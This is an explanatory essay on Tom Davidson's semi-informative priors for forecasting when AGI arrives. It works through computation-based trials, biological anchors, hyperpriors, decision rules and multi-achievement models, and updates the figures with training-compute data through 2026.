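Many AI researchers think that progress depends mainly on computation. To reflect this view, Davidson replaces total research in the growth model with the largest amount of computation used to develop any AI system so far. He would have preferred the total computation used in all AI research but found it harder to measure and forecast.

He again needs a first-trial probability. One way to get it is to use an exchange rate, *X*, where one doubling of total research has the same chance of producing AGI as *X* doublings of the largest training run. A higher *X* means computation matters less.

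To estimate *X*, Davidson uses an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings of efficiency. At 11% annual growth, total AI research doubled about once in the same period, so one doubling of research was equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation. He rounds this to *X* = 5.

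Computation can contribute less per doubling than research effort and still contribute more overall, because it has doubled much more often. A smaller contribution per doubling is therefore compatible with the common view that computation drives progress.

He then has to count the doublings. He starts with the computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, had cost about $4.6 million. Together these make an increase of 17.7 orders of magnitude, to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. For 2036 he assumes that the price falls by two more orders of magnitude and considers two levels of spending on the largest run. The cautious level is $100 million and the aggressive level is $100 billion. (The heading of his aggressive table has "million" where it should have "billion".)

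With *X* = 5, each order of magnitude counts as about 10.9 ordinary years. The increase up to 2020 is then worth 193 ordinary years of failure. The cautious scenario adds 3.3 orders of magnitude, or 36.5 ordinary years, which gives

36.5/(299 + 193.2 + 36.5) = 6.9%

The aggressive scenario adds 6.3 orders of magnitude and gives about 12%. The next table has Davidson's results for other values of *X*.

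| First-trial probability, per calendar year | Cautious, *X* = 1 | *X* = 5 | *X* = 10 | Aggressive, *X* = 1 | *X* = 5 | *X* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 15% | 11% | 8.7% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 15% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.58% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

Even someone who began at 1/3000 could reach 8% by 2036 if spending rose to $100 billion and a doubling of computation mattered as much as a doubling of research. But at *X* = 10 with cautious spending, counting computation gives nearly the same answers as counting years.

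### Anchors from biology

Davidson's other way to set the first-trial probability starts from the computation that produced human intelligence. He uses the underlying hypotheses only as anchors and doesn't believe any of them literally.

The lifetime anchor treats a human brain's development as a training run. Davidson's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10^15 FLOP per second would match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. Thirty years contain about 10^9 seconds, so a brain uses about 10^24 FLOP by age 30. The anchor gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest training run reaches that amount. The count still starts with the amount of computation one dollar bought in 1956.

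The evolutionary anchor uses a far larger amount, the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in the evolution of humans, which Ajeya Cotra had put at 10^41 FLOP. The anchor assumes an even chance that AGI arrives by the time AI development has used that much. The count starts much later, at 10^21 FLOP, because Davidson assumes here that developers will need at least as much computing power as a brain and will have to run their system for about two weeks to remove its faults. Two weeks of brain activity comes to about 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much, so AI developers had passed the starting point only shortly before 2020.

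| Method | $100 million by 2036 | $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, *X* = 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |

(The continuous formula, applied to the inputs Davidson states, gives slightly less for the lifetime anchor: 8.5% and 15%. It reproduces the other two rows almost exactly.)

The evolutionary anchor gives a higher chance of AGI than the lifetime anchor, even though it requires 10^17 times as much computation for even odds, because its start-time is later and fewer failures count against it. With one virtual success, the chance that the next order of magnitude of computation brings AGI depends on the distance from the start to the even-odds point plus the distance already covered without success. A larger total means a lower chance. In 2020 these distances were 18.2 and 17.7 orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor,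 and 20 and 2.5 for the evolutionary anchor.

Davidson averages these three methods with a fourth, which spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP. The averages are 11% with cautious spending and 20% with aggressive spending, and his central estimate is 15%. Two of the four methods start at 10^21 FLOP, so half of the weight goes to a very late start.

The start-time and the number of virtual successes matter more in these versions than when trials are years, because there are more failures to discount. For the researcher count, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the central estimate from 7.9% to 5.8% and the high estimate from 15% to 8.8%. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the central and high estimates to about 10% and 25%. Davidson takes both changes seriously and treats them as roughly cancelling out.

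### What happened to the largest training run

Training computation has grown far faster than Davidson's cautious scenario assumed. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The largest known training run is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record rose by 3.2 orders of magnitude in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, nearly the 3.3 that the cautious scenario assumed by 2036.

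Spending has also passed the level assumed in the cautious scenario. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. A forecaster still using the cautious scenario would have almost no trials left before 2036, and the evolutionary anchor would now give only a 0.4% chance of AGI by then.

The arrival of so much computation without AGI is weak evidence against these methods. Starting from GPT-3, the chance that AGI would arrive somewhere in the next 3.2 orders of magnitude was 13% on the evolutionary anchor, 8% on the lifetime anchor and 7% with *X* = 5. In each case failure was much the likelier outcome. It does lower the estimates a little. From 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the next tenfold increase carries a chance of

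- 1/(20 + 5.7 + 1) = 3.7% on the evolutionary anchor
- 1/(18.2 + 20.9 + 1) = 2.5% on the lifetime anchor
- 2.0% with *X* = 5

Errors in the estimate for Grok 4 hardly affect these figures. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they use, and Epoch AI labels some of its estimates for individual models speculative. Even if Grok 4 had used twice as much computation as Epoch AI estimates, the count would rise by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and the 3.7% figure would not change.

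A more serious problem is that record training computation may no longer measure progress well. Under Davidson's definition, a trial takes place only when somebody trains a system with more computation than anyone has used before. In September 2026, a model from 2025 still held the record in the public data, so by this count the field had made no attempts at AGI since that model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes how companies now put a great deal of computation into experiments on which training methods work best. It also notes that observers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals.

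Total computation would be closer to what Davidson wanted to measure, and estimates of it now exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the combined computation that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Switching to a total would change the forecast only if the total grew at a different rate from the largest training run to date. Each trial is a percentage increase in computation, so a total that was always ten times the largest run would give the same number of trials.

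### A growth scenario to 2036

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, since 2020. Ten more years at that rate would bring the largest training run to about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, ten million times the computation used to train Grok 4, but this is unlikely for several reasons.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computation used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. A developer can increase its computation faster than the supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computation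 at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Even if OpenAI took the entire supply, this would be a one-time increase of at most a factor of 10.

Longer training runs also contributed about a third of the total increase since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that the end of this trend could slow growth after 2027. Without that third, growth would fall from a factor of 5 a year to a factor of about 3.

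A plausible scenario is therefore that the largest run grows by a factor of 5 for one more year, then by a factor of 2.5 a year for three years, and then for six years only as fast as computation gets cheaper, because budgets stay level. If the price falls at the rate Davidson assumed, two orders of magnitude in sixteen years, the largest run grows by 2.65 orders of magnitude in total and reaches about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2036. Davidson's aggressive scenario ended only slightly higher, at 6 × 10^29 FLOP, so growth would now have to slow markedly to end near the level he considered aggressive in 2021.

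| Growth from 2027 to 2036 | Largest run in 2036, FLOP | Evolutionary anchor | Lifetime anchor | *X* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling prices only | 9 × 10^27 | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Slowing, as described | 2 × 10^29 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Factor of 2.5 every year | 5 × 10^30 | 13% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| Factor of 5 every year | 5 × 10^33 | 21% | 15% | 13% |

The entries are probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036, given that computation up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP has not produced it. Unlike in the yearly count, the time remaining affects these probabilities only through how much it allows computation to grow.

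Counting research effort or computation makes the forecast depend on investment, which depends on how well AI is doing. Davidson notes that anyone would spend $100 billion on a training run only if earlier systems had shown great promise. Rapid growth in the number of researchers is also a sign that earlier research went well. None of his trial definitions uses this information. A forecaster who adopts a high-growth scenario because today's AI systems are impressive has used evidence that the prior is supposed to exclude, and must avoid counting it again later.

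### If algorithms improve faster

The study behind *X* = 5 concerned image recognition, where algorithms became more efficient by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If language-model algorithms have instead improved by a factor of 3 a year, *X* would be about 10.5, with total research doubling every 6.6 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 in the slowing scenario would then fall from 5.2% to 3.3%.

Faster progress lowers the forecast, perverse as that seems, because *X* only sets the value of research relative to computation. Davidson fixes the value of research beforehand, from the record of other fields, so if each doubling of research turns out to be worth more doublings of computation, each doubling of computation must be worth less. The calculation does not treat better algorithms as bringing AGI closer. Someone who thinks it should could count effective computation, which multiplies the size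 of a run by the efficiency of its algorithms, but would then need a new first-trial probability and a new count of past trials.

The falling cost of running language models is not a suitable basis for setting *X*, because it reflects the cost of using models rather than training them, and part of the fall comes from cheaper chips. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Even the lowest of these factors would put *X* at 21.

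Davidson thought his estimate of *X* might be too low, because researchers also contribute in ways that an efficiency measure misses, such as inventing new kinds of model. But companies also use a large amount of computation for experiments. If better algorithms come partly from those experiments, the ImageNet comparison attributes to researchers some progress that came from computation, and the true *X* is lower than he estimated. At *X* = 1, the slowing scenario gives 9.1% by 2036. The forecast moves by almost six percentage points between *X* = 1 and *X* = 10.5, which is about twice the gap between the two biological anchors and far more than any plausible error in the size of Grok 4 would cause.

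### When growth slows

Research and computation can't keep growing at their recent rates for long. If the number of AI researchers kept growing by 11% a year, it would eventually exceed the world's population. The table shows how much the forecast dates depend on growth after 2036. It assumes a first-trial probability of 1/300, 11% annual growth until 2036, and no AGI by the end of 2026.

| AI research after 2036 | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
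|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 11% | 2048 | 2090 | 2217 |
| Yearly effort grows at 4.3% | 2052 | 2148 | 2463 |
| Yearly effort stays constant | 2058 | about 4600 | over a billion years from now |
| For comparison: trials are calendar years | 2067 | 2149 | 2395 |

Slower research growth delays the 10% date by at most a decade, because much of the growth that determines that date comes before or soon after 2036. It delays the median far more. With a constant number of researchers, total research doubles in ten years, then in twenty, then in forty, so trials become less and less frequent. Davidson considers the resulting long tail convenient for readers who think the yearly count gives too little probability to AGI taking a very long time.

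In the second row, the median is later than when trials are calendar years, even though AI research never grows more slowly than a typical field. The 70 years to 2026 count as 174 ordinary years of failure instead of 70, which lowers the estimated chance of success per trial. If growth then returns to normal, only a short period of fast growth adds extra future trials to offset this. Counting research makes AGI more likely in the next few decades because of expected growth, and without that growth the same method can make AGI look further off.

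The computation versions are even more sensitive, as their 10% dates show.

| Growth of the largest run from 2027 | Evolutionary anchor | Lifetime anchor | *X* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 5 every year | 2031 | 2033 | 2034 |
| Factor of 2.5 every year | 2034 | 2037 | 2040 |
| Slowing, then falling prices only | 2038 | 2050 | 2058 |
| Falling prices only | 2049 | 2061 | 2069 |

Depending on the method, the forecast dates for the fastest and slowest paths are 18 to 35 years apart. The three methods differ from each other by only three years on the fastest path and by 20 on the slowest. For the next few decades, a forecaster who counts computation should therefore pay at least as much attention to chip supply and budgets as to comparisons with brains and evolution. If the largest run stopped growing, there would be no further trials, and the chance of AGI would stay at zero no matter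 how many researchers kept working.

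## Combining several priors into one forecast

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts years, 8% if he counts research and 15% if he counts computation. A forecaster who can't choose between these update rules can weight each by how plausible it seems and average their forecasts. Some rules gave AGI a good chance of arriving by 2020, so the weights should shift toward the others as the years pass without AGI. A set of weights that changes in this way is called a hyperprior.

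The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each update rule an initial weight, judged from the standpoint of 1956.
2. Work out the chance of no AGI by 2020 under each rule.
3. Multiply each weight by that chance, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Average the rules' forecasts using the new weights.

Suppose a forecaster divides her weight equally between first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, with yearly trials, one virtual success and a 1956 start. At 1/100, the chance of 64 straight failures was 99/163, or 61%. At 1/1000 it was 999/1063, or 94%. The weight on 1/100 therefore falls to 0.61/(0.61 + 0.94), or 39%, and the weight on 1/1000 rises to 61%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

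0.39 × 8.9% + 0.61 × 1.5% = 4.4%

If she had kept the weights equal, it would have been 5.2%. With failures counted to the end of 2026, revising the weights moves the 10% date from 2061 to 2069 and the median from 2452 to 2567.

The initial weights must not reflect the failure to develop AGI so far. Someone who gives the 1/100 prior a low weight because it made AGI by 2020 fairly likely, and then also updates the weights on that failure, counts the same 64 years of evidence twice.

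Davidson tried several combinations of first-trial probabilities, always starting from equal weights.

| First-trial probabilities | Weights after failure to 2020 | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 39%, 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17%, 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 7%, 36%, 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | 49%, 51% | 0.82% | 0.80% |

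Revising the weights makes the most difference when one of the rules gave a very high probability of early success in 1956. The bottom row barely changes because both of its rules gave a very high probability to 64 years of failure.

The same holds for rules that count different things. Davidson paired the yearly count with an aggressive computation rule, in which a doubling of computation matters as much as a doubling of research. The computation rule's weight fell from 50% to 23%, and the joint forecast fell from 13% to 8.3%. The late-starting evolutionary anchor gained a little weight when he paired it with the yearly count.

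Failure also lowers the forecast more under a mixture of rules than under a single rule with the same starting probability. In a note in Open Philanthropy's original copy of the report, two forecasters start at 1/300 and use half a virtual success. The first uses a single rule, and a century of failure lowers her estimate to 1/500. The second splits her weight equally between rules that start at 1/200 and 1/600, and the same century lowers her estimate to 1/550. She would need about 0.65 virtual successes to match the first forecaster. Someone who adopts a hyperprior should therefore raise the number of virtual successes a little, or she will count the same uncertainty twice.

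### Why fixed weights are inconsistent

Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through an example in which Alex considers two theories about a red button. One is that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and the other is that the button never makes a sound. Alex gives each theory a weight of 50% and refuses to change these weights.

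Alex is 50% sure that the button never works, so he must think there is at least a 50% chance that the first three presses will all be silent. But if we ask him about one press at a time, he gives each a 25% chance of making a sound, however many silent presses came before. This makes the chance of three silent presses 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Because these answers conflict, someone could place one bet with him on all three presses and opposing bets on each press in turn, so that he loses money whatever the button does. The two answers agree if he lowers the weight he gives to the button working after each silent press.

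A forecaster who keeps fixed weights on several priors for AGI has the same problem. If in 1956 she gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, her chance of AGI by 2020 is 23% if she averages the two 64-year forecasts, but 24% if she averages the two chances for each year and then combines the years. The gap grows when one of the theories is that AGI will never happen. If she keeps a 20% weight on that theory and 80% on a first-trial probability of 1/300, she gives AGI a chance of 0.8/(300 + *n*) in the year after *n* years without it. Over enough years, these chances make AGI certain to arrive, even though she gives a 20% chance that it never will.

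If the forecaster adds up yearly chances to reach a distant date such as 2100, she has to revise the weights every year after 2020. She can instead use the 2020 weights once to average the rules' whole forecasts for 2100, which gives the same answer.

### The possibility that AGI is impossible

Every update rule described so far implies that AGI will eventually arrive if effort continues to grow. A hyperprior can allow for the possibility that it never will by including an "AGI is impossible" rule, which gives every trial a zero chance of success. Because this rule assigns failure a probability of 1, each year without AGI raises its weight.

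With an initial weight of 20% on impossibility and the rest on a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight on impossibility after 64 failures is

0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.82) = 23%

where 0.82 is the chance of 64 failures at 1/300. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 77% of 4.2%, or 3.2%.

| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility after failure to 2020 | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight on impossibility | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility |
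|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

In the table, raising the first-trial probability above 1/50 lowers the forecast probability of AGI. Someone who started at 1/10 would have given only a 12% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2020. If the only alternative she considered was that AGI is impossible, she should now mostly believe that.

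If *f* is the number of virtual failures, or *N* − 1, the forecast in the third column is 12.8*f*/((*f* + 80)(*f* + 12.8)). It peaks at exactly *f* = 32, where the first-trial probability is 1/33 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.2%. This is the highest forecast that any first-trial probability can give with yearly trials from 1956, one virtual success and an initial 20% probability that AGI is impossible.

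Davidson takes the jump to 67% as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. But the jump depends on having only two theories. If the forecaster starts with 20% on impossibility and 40% each on 1/10 and 1/1000, the weight on impossibility rises only to 32%, because the failures are nearly as likely if AGI is possible but very hard. So the jump supports including some pessimistic rules as much as it supports rejecting optimistic ones.

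The drop from 4.2% to 3.2% may also be too large. Davidson justified 1/300 partly on the grounds that it gives a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort. If that 25% already allowed for AGI being impossible, then the chance within a century must be 31% if AGI is possible, and the first-trial probability has to rise to 1/221. The forecast for 2036 is then 4.0%, close to the original 4.2%. The 20% weight on impossibility lowers the forecast to 3.2% only for someone who chose 1/300 assuming that AGI was possible.

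Distant dates are more sensitive to the 20% weight. With failures counted to the end of 2026 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, it moves the 10% date from 2067 to 2082 and the median from 2395 to 2725. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, there is no median date, because the chance that AGI ever arrives is only about 31%.

### Low, central and high settings

Davidson combined all these elements three times, to get a cautious forecast, a central one and an aggressive one.

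| Setting | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start-time | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% late | 20% on 1956, 80% late |
| Initial weight on counting years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on counting research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on counting computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
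| Yearly growth of AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Spending on the largest training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The 2036 figures are conditional on no AGI by the end of 2020. The central 8% is rounded from 7.5% in his detailed table, and a note to the same passage gives 7.3%. For 2100, he assumes that after 2036 the number of AI researchers grows by only 4.3% a year and spending on the largest run stays level while computation gets cheaper.

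(His appendix lists the inputs again, with two differences. It shows that the low setting uses half a virtual success, which the main table leaves out. It also gives 11% growth in research for the high setting. Recalculating the high forecast gives 17.9% with 16% growth and 16.7% with 11%, so the main table's 16% seems to be the figure he used.)

In his summary post, Davidson says that he set the initial weights by intuition. His full report suggests giving less weight to rules that depend on speculative reasoning and more to rules that use more information about the inputs to AI research. The computation rules lose weight on the first consideration and gain it on the second. The report also suggests giving more weight to counting years if the forecaster already allowed for fast growth when choosing the first-trial probability. Davidson found the first two considerations about equally persuasive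 and gave the three counts equal weight. The hyperprior makes the method consistent but hardly changes the central estimate, since a simple average of his estimates, with no revision of the weights and no allowance for impossibility, also gave 8%, with a range of 1.5% to 16%.

### What drives the spread

We can see how much each group of settings matters by changing one group at a time from the central settings. The central forecast for 2036, recalculated from the listed inputs, is 7.4%.

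| Setting changed | AGI by 2036 with its low value | AGI by 2036 with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 4.8% | 10% |
| Weights on the three counts and on impossibility | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| Growth in research and spending on computation | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Start-time for counting years and research | no change | 8.1% |

(For the last change, Davidson reports 7.4% instead of 8.1%. His figure matches what the formulas give if only the yearly count moves to a 2000 start.)

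Two changes account for almost all of the drop from the central forecast of 7.4% to the low forecast of 1.3%. Lowering the first-trial probability to 1/1000 reduces the forecast to 4.8%, and switching to the low weights, which exclude computation, reduces it to 1.7%. Using half a virtual success and assuming slower growth in research account for the rest. Updating the weights on the failure to 2020 has almost no effect, because both rules with weight in the low setting assigned that failure a probability of at least 90%.

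The high forecast needs more changes. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/100 gives 10%. Starting the yearly and research counts in 2000 then raises the forecast to 13%, faster growth and higher spending raise it to 16%, and the high weights raise it to 18%. The late start adds more than three percentage points after the first-trial probability is raised, but less than one when changed by itself. Davidson ranks the first-trial probability as the most important input, followed by the trial definition, the growth forecasts and the start-time. The first-trial probability also matters most in the recalculation, but when it is high, the start-time matters more than its last place suggests.

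The central forecast also depends heavily on a single rule, the evolutionary anchor, which supplies 2.8 of the 7.4 percentage points despite an initial weight of only 15%. It contributes this much because it gives a 16% chance of AGI by 2036 on its own and loses little weight for past failure. Removing it and scaling up the other weights lowers the central forecast to 5.5%. A figure closer to 5% than 8% is therefore more appropriate for readers who doubt that evolution is evidence of how much computation AGI needs.

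### How the central forecast has moved since 2020

The central forecast can also start from the end of 2026, again assuming that no existing system meets the definition of AGI. This version assumes that research keeps growing by 11% a year until 2036 and by the typical 4.3% after that, and that the largest training run follows the slowing path described in the previous section. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4.3%. It reaches 10% in about 2060, compared with about 2047 in the forecast from 2020.

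Six years without AGI have therefore moved the 10% date by about 13 years. If trials were counted only by calendar year, the date would have moved by less than seven. The difference comes mostly from computation. In the central setting, the largest training run grows by 4.3 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2036. Developers had achieved 3.2 of those by 2025, so most of the trials that made the 2020 forecast so high have already taken place.

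A forecaster can also combine Davidson's result with forecasts made by other methods. Epoch AI's comparison of published forecasts lists his model as reaching a 10% probability by 2044, with a median after 2100. It gives the model a subjective weight of 0.28, and gives 0.50 to Ajeya Cotra's forecast from training computation, whose median is 2052. These weights reflect how much people trust each model, taking into account the inside-view evidence that Davidson left out, so they serve a different purpose from the weights in his hyperprior.

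### From a range of forecasts to a decision

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, objected to averaging the priors. He agreed that a forecaster should hold several priors and revise their weights as evidence arrives, but argued that averaging them into a single probability discards information about how unsure she is. For example, a coin we know to be fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a probability of 1/2 for heads, but we might reasonably bet on them differently. He thought the chance of AGI by 2036 was not very interesting in itself, and that the report should have addressed how to make decisions with such an uncertain forecast.

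The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This rule requires only the average forecast. Halpern prefers a rule based on regret, which is how much worse an action is expected to turn out than the best available action. The forecaster calculates each action's regret under each prior, multiplies it by that prior's weight and chooses the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. As the evidence comes to favour a single prior, the two rules come to give the same choice.

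In his reply, Davidson agreed that combining the priors was a real choice, suitable for someone who maximises expected value but not for everyone. He illustrated the difference with the decision whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted priors, one assigns probability 1 to AGI being near, and the other four assign probability 1 to it being far away. Investing then has an expected value of 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so someone who maximises expected value would not invest. Someone who follows the regret rule would invest, because the most she can regret investing is 1 and the most she can regret not investing is 2.

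The two rules give much closer results when the forecasts range from 1% to 18%. Suppose preparing for AGI costs one unit and prevents a loss of *S* units if AGI arrives by 2036. With an average forecast of 8%, preparing has a higher expected value than not preparing if *S* is above 12.5. The regret from preparing is 1 − 0.01*S* under the 1% forecast, and the regret from not preparing is 0.18*S* − 1 under the 18% forecast. If these two forecasts have equal weight, preparing is the better choice under the regret rule when *S* is above 10.5. The rules therefore give different answers only when *S* is between 10.5 and 12.5.

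This is because, for a choice between two actions like these, the regret rule with equal weights amounts to using the midpoint of the range as the probability. In Davidson's example the priors run from 0% to 100%, so the midpoint is 50%, far above the average of 20%. The midpoint of 1% and 18% is 9.5%, which is close to 8%. A rule that considers only the worst case would differ more, because it would use the 18% forecast alone and recommend preparing whenever *S* is above 5.6.

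The weights can also reverse which rule is more cautious. If the 18% forecast has half the weight of the 1% forecast, preparing is the better choice under the regret rule only when *S* is above 15, so the rule leads to preparing in fewer cases than expected value does. Davidson's settings don't include these weights, because he calls the low and high estimates "quite extreme" but never says how likely either is to be right, an omission Halpern also criticised. Davidson left the comparison of decision rules to later work because it would require listing the available actions and estimating how good each would be for each possible arrival date.

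## How the shape of the distribution changes the dates

Except for the method that spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude of computation, every update rule so far gives AGI's arrival the same kind of distribution. Under this distribution, AGI is most likely to arrive on the first trial and less likely to arrive on each later one. The chance that the next trial succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed, also falls with every failure. Few technologies seem to arrive this way, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the result comes from the shape of the distribution and how much from the inputs.

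### The objection to a constant chance

The model assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, and only the forecaster's estimate of *p* changes. Critics object that inventions have prerequisites. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. Humphry Davy could make expensive, short-lived electric lights by the early nineteenth century, and the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about forty years before Thomas Edison's. The chance of a practical bulb was close to zero for most of history and rose steeply once the materials and theory were good enough. If AGI is similar, forecasters can learn little about the chance of success in the 2030s from the failures of the 1960s.

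Edison's search for a filament resembles a series of trials, since he tested thousands of plant materials and each had a small chance of working. But that search was a short part of the effort to make a light bulb, whereas the trials in the model cover the whole effort to build AGI.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. AGI will come in stages that build on earlier ones, so the chance of developing it in the first few years was lower than the model implies. His simplest remedy is to start counting later, for example in 1966, which hardly changes the forecast. He concedes that this makes the chance jump from zero to its full value in a single year, when it would have risen gradually.

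His main reply is that the forecast doesn't depend on the assumption. An update rule implies a probability that AGI will first arrive in each year, and a forecaster can adopt those probabilities without believing in trials. For example, a hidden timer could be set to go off after a number of years drawn at random from this distribution, with nothing left to chance after that. An observer who knew the distribution but not the number would make the same forecasts as the trial model, and would lower the yearly chance in the same way after each year the timer didn't go off. AGI could likewise depend on prerequisites that will be met at a fixed but unknown date.

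With this reply, Davidson no longer needs to assume a constant chance, but he acknowledges that he also loses the reason for choosing this distribution over any other. He therefore argues that the choice matters little, because he thinks the forecast depends on how hard AGI looked beforehand, how much failure should lower the estimated chance of success, and how fast the inputs to research will grow. He expects that using another distribution, with these three things unchanged, would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. The exception would be a distribution that singled out the years from 2020 to 2036, which the isolated person of 1956 could not justify.

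One of his checks makes the probability decline more slowly. With infinitely many virtual successes, the conditional chance never falls. A flat distribution goes further, giving every year the same probability as seen from 1956.

| First-trial probability | One virtual success | Infinitely many | Flat, as printed | Flat, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% | 44% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
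| 1/500 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The table is supposed to show the chance of AGI by 2036 given failure up to 2020, but the printed flat column leaves out that condition. At 1/100 per year, the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 have a 16% chance in total, as seen from 1956. Failure through the end of 2020 rules out 64% of the probability, so the chance rises to 16/36, or 44%.

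The corrected figure is five times the standard 8.9%, so the distribution's shape can matter a lot when the first-trial probability is high. The difference is this large because a flat distribution with a first-trial probability of 1/100 makes AGI certain by 2056, which nobody in 1956 had grounds to believe. At 1/300, the flat distribution doesn't reach certainty until 2256, and its forecast stays within a factor of two of the standard one for that probability.

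### AGI as several achievements

It is more realistic to suppose that AGI requires several separate achievements. These might be capabilities, such as vision, language, planning and social skills, or research breakthroughs. Davidson calls this the conjunctive model. In it, each achievement has its own semi-informative prior, the achievements are independent, and AGI arrives when the last one is complete. The chance that all are complete by a given date is therefore the product of their separate chances.

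Suppose there are two, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The calculation is:

1. Each has a 100/199, or 50%, chance of completion within a century, so AGI has a 25% chance, the same as in the standard model at 1/300.
2. By 2020 each has a 64/163 chance of completion, so AGI has a 15.4% chance of having arrived.
3. By 2036 each has an 80/179 chance, which gives AGI 20.0%.
4. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, its chance by 2036 is (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4%.

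The standard model gives 4.2%. With a hundred achievements and the same 25% within a century, Davidson gets 6.9%. (The formula gives 7.0%.)

Requiring more achievements raises the forecast because it moves probability from the early decades, which have already passed, to later ones. With two achievements, AGI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving in the first year, instead of 1 in 300. Later decades must make up the difference to keep the century's total at 25%. The yearly chance overtakes the standard model's after 25 to 50 years of effort.

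The forecaster also doesn't know how many achievements remain. In the example with two achievements, given that AGI had not been built by 2020, there is a 56% chance that only one is missing and a 44% chance that both are. If one is missing, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9%. If both are missing, it is 0.8%. The weighted average is again 5.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where only one is missing.

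The size and even the direction of the change depend on which belief the forecaster keeps fixed. The next table compares the standard model at 1/300 with other models matched to it over different periods.

| Period over which the models agree | Chance of AGI in that period | One achievement | Two | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 14% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| 100 years | 25% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
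| 500 years | 63% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

The last three columns show the chance of AGI by 2036, given that it had not been developed by 2020. Davidson says that matching the models over 50 years gives a smaller increase than matching them over 100, but the formula gives a larger one. With a hundred achievements, the formula more than doubles the forecast, slightly exceeding his limit of a factor of two.

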